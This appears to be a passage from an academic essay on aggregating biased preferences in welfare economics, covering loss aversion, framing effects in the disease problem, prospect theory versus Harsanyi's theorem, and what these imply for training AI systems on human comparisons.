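The planner gives the garden to Ben if nobody owns it yet, but leaves it with Ann if she already owns it. The planner transfers it only if the new owner values it more than twice as much as the old one. Using the mean loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues estimated, the planner would still leave the garden with Ann. Using the average of 1.31 that Walasek and colleagues found, the planner would give it to Ben, because Ann's loss would count as only 131.

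The total also depends on how the planner divides up reforms. Suppose one reform takes 100 from Ann and gives Ben 150, while another takes 100 from Ben and gives Ann 150. With losses counted double, each reform scores 150 − 200 = −50 on its own, and the planner rejects both. Together they leave Ann and Ben 50 better off each, so a planner who scores reforms one at a time can reject a package that everybody wants.

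If losing the garden really does hurt Ann as much as the doubled loss implies, the planner should count that hurt. But her valuation on the day of the decision doesn't show how long the hurt will last. If she gets over it in a year and Ben would enjoy the garden for thirty years, doubling her whole stake gives her too much weight.

### Buying and selling prices

To put a value on a park or a clean lake, an economist can ask what people would pay for it or what they would demand to give it up. Across many studies and kinds of goods, people demand on average 3.28 times what they would pay. The ratio is 6.23 for environmental goods. For health care, it averaged 1.73 across 19 experiments and subgroups, ranging from 0.60 to 4.01.

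Loss aversion could produce a gap of roughly this size. Suppose a good is worth g dollars as a gain and losses count λ times as much. The owner demands λg to part with it. If a buyer also treats the price as a loss, she will pay only g/λ, so the ratio of the two prices is λ², or about 3.8 when λ is 1.955. If buyers don't treat ordinary spending as a loss, the ratio is 1.955. The overall average falls between these figures, but the environmental average is well above both.

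Something else must therefore contribute to the environmental gap, and part of the gap need not come from bias, because people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Hypothetical questions don't fully explain the gap either. It is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public ones, and smaller among people with experience valuing the good in real markets.

A policy decision can depend on whether people are asked what they would pay to keep something or what they would accept to give it up. Suppose a factory would gain $500,000 by polluting a lake that 1,000 people enjoy, and each of them would pay $200 to keep it clean. Their total offer is $200,000, which is less than the factory's gain, so the pollution is allowed. If each would demand 6.23 times as much to give the lake up, their total claim is $1,246,000 and the lake stays clean. The outcome depends on whether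 the law treats the lake as theirs, which can't be determined from their valuations.

### The disease problem

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. They described the same two programmes to different groups in different words.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Share choosing the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
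| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | about 70% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | about 20% |

In a referendum, the sure programme would win easily if the ballot described lives saved and lose heavily if it described deaths. Prospect theory predicts this reversal if people's reference point is 600 deaths under the first wording and no deaths under the second.

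The shift is too large to come from a few undecided people. If the two groups were alike, at most 20 per cent of people would choose the sure programme under both wordings, so at least 50 per cent would choose it when they read about lives saved but choose the gamble when they read about deaths.

A better voting method would not help, because the problem arises even when everyone agrees. If everyone in a town switched in this way, they would unanimously prefer the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. The Pareto principle, which requires society to follow unanimous preferences, would then commit the town to preferring each programme to the other.

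The effect has held up fairly well, though it is smaller than it first appeared. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) recounts that when 36 teams repeated the experiment, they found an effect between 53 and 67 per cent of the original size. Kahneman recalled that Tversky had found the effect among public-health officials, who reacted with "embarrassed silence" when told. David Mandel suggested that the wording caused the effect, since "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200. The Data Colada post *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) reported that the effect persists with more precise wording.

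Gaines ran a version about COVID restrictions with 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, and the share choosing the sure option differed by only about five percentage points between the two wordings. Most of the 11 other estimates from that year were at least as large as the 36 teams' result, and the few people in Gaines's survey who knew somebody who had died of COVID showed a larger gap, of about 20 points. Both findings count against the explanation that people think harder about a disease they are living through. The gap may instead have been small because Gaines repeated the figure of 600 in the lives-saved version, which made the two options easier to compare.

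Even a small effect of wording can change the result of a vote. Among the 353 people who knew nobody who had died, 54 per cent chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 48 per cent when they read about deaths. The sure option therefore had a majority under only one wording, although chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Across 146 experiments on moral judgements more generally, with 49,564 participants, wording shifted judgements by about half a standard deviation when different people saw each version, although there are signs of publication bias.

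### Sharing a prize or tossing for it

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every individual maximises expected utility. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben both weight a 50% chance of winning at 0.42, as the 1992 version of prospect theory implies. They can toss a coin for a prize worth 10 to the winner, or share a smaller prize worth 4.5 to each.

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss, as they value it beforehand | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
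| Toss, if Ann wins | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Toss, if Ben wins | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sharing | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Ann and Ben both prefer to share. But a planner who adds up welfare would prefer the toss, because it produces a total of 10 however the coin lands, while sharing produces only 9. If Ann and Ben maximised expected utility, they would each value the toss at 5 and agree with the planner.

The planner has to either overrule a unanimous preference, choose an option that is worse by her own standard whatever happens, or stop ranking sure outcomes by their total.

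McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, found a method that works whatever people's attitudes to risk. They start from a single ranking of personal lotteries, which already includes comparisons between people. To evaluate a social option, the planner imagines somebody with an equal chance of being each member of society and asks how good that person's lottery is. This is the only method that satisfies three conditions:

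- The social ranking depends only on the lottery that each person faces.
- If everyone faces the same lottery, society ranks it as they do.
- Swapping people's places in one branch of a social lottery makes no difference.

This method treats giving the large prize directly to Ann as an even chance of 10, which is worth 4.2. Society therefore prefers sharing, even when no coin is tossed. The planner is no longer adding up welfare, because the method has turned Ann's and Ben's caution about lotteries into an aversion to inequality.

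The social ranking can also reproduce the Allais pattern. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, the planner can give two people a welfare of 1 each, or give one of them 5 and the other 0. There are also two bystanders, whom the choice doesn't affect. Yet for one cautious attitude to risk, the equal division is better if the bystanders have 1 each, and the unequal one is better if they have 0 each.

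The method can also violate unanimity. Suppose Ben gets nothing either way, while Ann can have 3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4. With the 1992 weights, and value proportional to welfare, the gamble is worth 2.43 to Ann, so she prefers the certain 3. Somebody with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben would choose between a 50 per cent chance of 3, worth 1.26, and a 40 per cent chance of 4, worth 1.48. The method therefore selects the gamble, even though Ann prefers the certain 3 and Ben is indifferent.

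McCarthy and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under their conditions, if people's preferences violate a form of the independence axiom, society must give up a matching form of the Pareto principle. They observe that critics can treat this result as evidence against such preferences, while defenders can treat it as evidence against the Pareto principle.

Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004), in *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, report that when everyone agrees on the probabilities, some versions of prospect theory do allow society to respect unanimity both before and after the risk is resolved. In the coin example, this would work if Ann and Ben applied the weight of 0.42 to each side of the coin separately, even when both sides bring the same result. Sharing would then be worth 2 × 0.42 × 4.5 = 3.78, and both would prefer the toss. But a certain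 4.5 would lose value merely because it was described as the result of a coin toss. The 1992 theory avoids this by making weights depend on how outcomes rank, and Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and Aggregation of Preferences under Uncertainty*, report that aggregation is essentially impossible with such weights.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Expected utility maximisers face a similar conflict if they hold different beliefs. Suppose a scheme raises Ann's utility by 8 and lowers Ben's by 10 if it rains, and raises Ben's by 8 and lowers Ann's by 10 if it stays dry. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2, so both support the scheme, although it lowers their total utility by 2 whether or not it rains.

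*Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) proved that such conflicts are unavoidable under Savage's axioms when people's beliefs and tastes differ enough. Society can then satisfy weak versions of the Pareto principle only through some form of dictatorship. It cannot satisfy the strong version, under which one person's strict preference decides if nobody else objects.

Mongin (2016) would give up the Pareto principle in these cases, which he calls "spurious unanimity" because people agree for conflicting reasons. That seems right for the rain scheme, since Ann's and Ben's forecasts can't both be accurate. If the principle applies only where people share beliefs, the preferences of expected utility maximisers can be combined again, as Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) explain.

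In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin examines another way out, which is to let society's utility function vary with the state of the world. Society could then add Ann's and Ben's expected gains and approve the scheme with a score of 12.4. But this amounts to counting Ann's welfare nine times as much as Ben's when it rains, and a ninth as much when it is dry, purely because their forecasts differ. Mongin also shows that more limited impossibility results return under a theory that also determines what people's beliefs are.

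Even when people share the same beliefs, it may be impossible to combine their preferences if they dislike unknown probabilities. Suppose a ball from an urn of unknown composition decides whether Ann or Ben gets a prize worth 1. If each of them assumes the least favourable composition, both value the draw at 0 and would rather have 0.1 each for certain, even though one of them will win the prize. Gajdos and colleagues proved that a society meeting their conditions can take account of two or more people only if all of those people are neutral towards unknown probabilities. Otherwise, one person's preferences decide everything.

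Restricting the Pareto principle to shared beliefs doesn't remove this obstacle. Gajdos and colleagues show that society can again add utilities if it drops a weak form of the sure-thing principle, which says that what two options have in common should not reverse the preference between them. But the planner can then no longer reject an option just because another is better in every possible case. Aggregation is also possible if everyone has the same preferences over ordinary lotteries, but that leaves little disagreement to resolve.

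Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, extended the impossibility to a much wider class of preferences. Within that class, society can respect both unanimity and dominance only if everyone maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs. Dominance is the rule that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Zuber finds narrower versions of the Pareto principle most promising, such as one that applies only to outcomes that everybody ranks the same way. The theorem assumes that people satisfy independence when they know the probabilities, so it doesn't cover someone who overweights a stated 1 per cent chance.

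Ann and Ben's wish to share the prize is harder to dismiss than their support for the rain scheme, because both know the coin is fair. The planner has some reason to overrule them and toss the coin if their weighting of probabilities is a mistake. But if it is what they want on reflection, tossing the coin would impose a risk that both have refused.

### Three ways to count biased people

A planner could add up people's values as they stand, correct each person's values before adding them, or rely only on comparisons that hold in every frame. These methods give different answers for the garden, which is worth 100 to Ann and 150 to Ben when they value it as a gain.

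| Method | If Ann has the garden | If Ben has the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Add values as they stand | Ann keeps it | Ben keeps it |
| Correct for loss aversion first | it goes to Ben | Ben keeps it |
| Use only comparisons that hold in every frame | undecided | undecided |

Adding people's values without correcting for bias requires no theory of error, but it favours whoever already owns the garden. In the disease example, it lets whoever words the question determine which programme is chosen.

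Correcting people's preferences first gives the same answer from either starting point, but a mistaken correction harms somebody else's interests as well as distorting a preference. Suppose another owner, Carla, isn't loss-averse and asks for 200 because the garden is worth 200 to her. A planner who divides her figure by the average coefficient of 1.955 gets 102 and gives the garden to Ben, who values it at 150. In the disease example, correction is easier to justify because the wording doesn't affect what happens to anyone, but the right corrected answer is less clear. If only the expected number of lives matters, the programmes tie at 200 saved. Neither wording shows how much risk people would accept without its influence.

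The frame rule, based on Bernheim and Rangel's proposal, turns each valuation into a range. The garden is worth between 100 and 200 to Ann and between 150 and 300 to Ben, so the ranges overlap and the rule leaves the planner undecided. If the garden were worth 250 to Ben even as a gain, he would get it in every frame. *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) provides a theoretical basis for this approach by showing that if each person's preferences correspond to a set of expected utility functions, a set of broadly utilitarian sums can represent society's preferences. But someone still has to keep the garden while the planner is undecided, and in practice this will usually be the present owner.

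In the disease problem, the frame rule would ignore everyone whose choice changes with the wording. On the rounded figures from 1981, the people who would choose the gamble under both wordings outnumber those who would choose the sure programme under both by ten percentage points. This gap stays the same however many people switch in the unexpected direction, because each of them reduces both groups equally. The gamble would win, but the rule would count the votes of no more than half the population.

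Developers who train AI systems on many people's comparisons face the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. Suppose β is 1 and half the comparisons use each wording of the disease problem. The sure programme then gets 45 per cent of the choices, and its fitted utility is 0.2 lower than the gamble's. The model would give the same result for a population in which 45 per cent preferred the sure programme and 55 per cent preferred the gamble, whatever the wording.

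More data of this kind would average out random errors but not a bias that everyone shares. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system could learn people's biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out unless the designers limit the kinds of error they allow for. In the disease problem, showing each person both wordings would at least separate bias from disagreement, because people with firm views would give the same answer both times.
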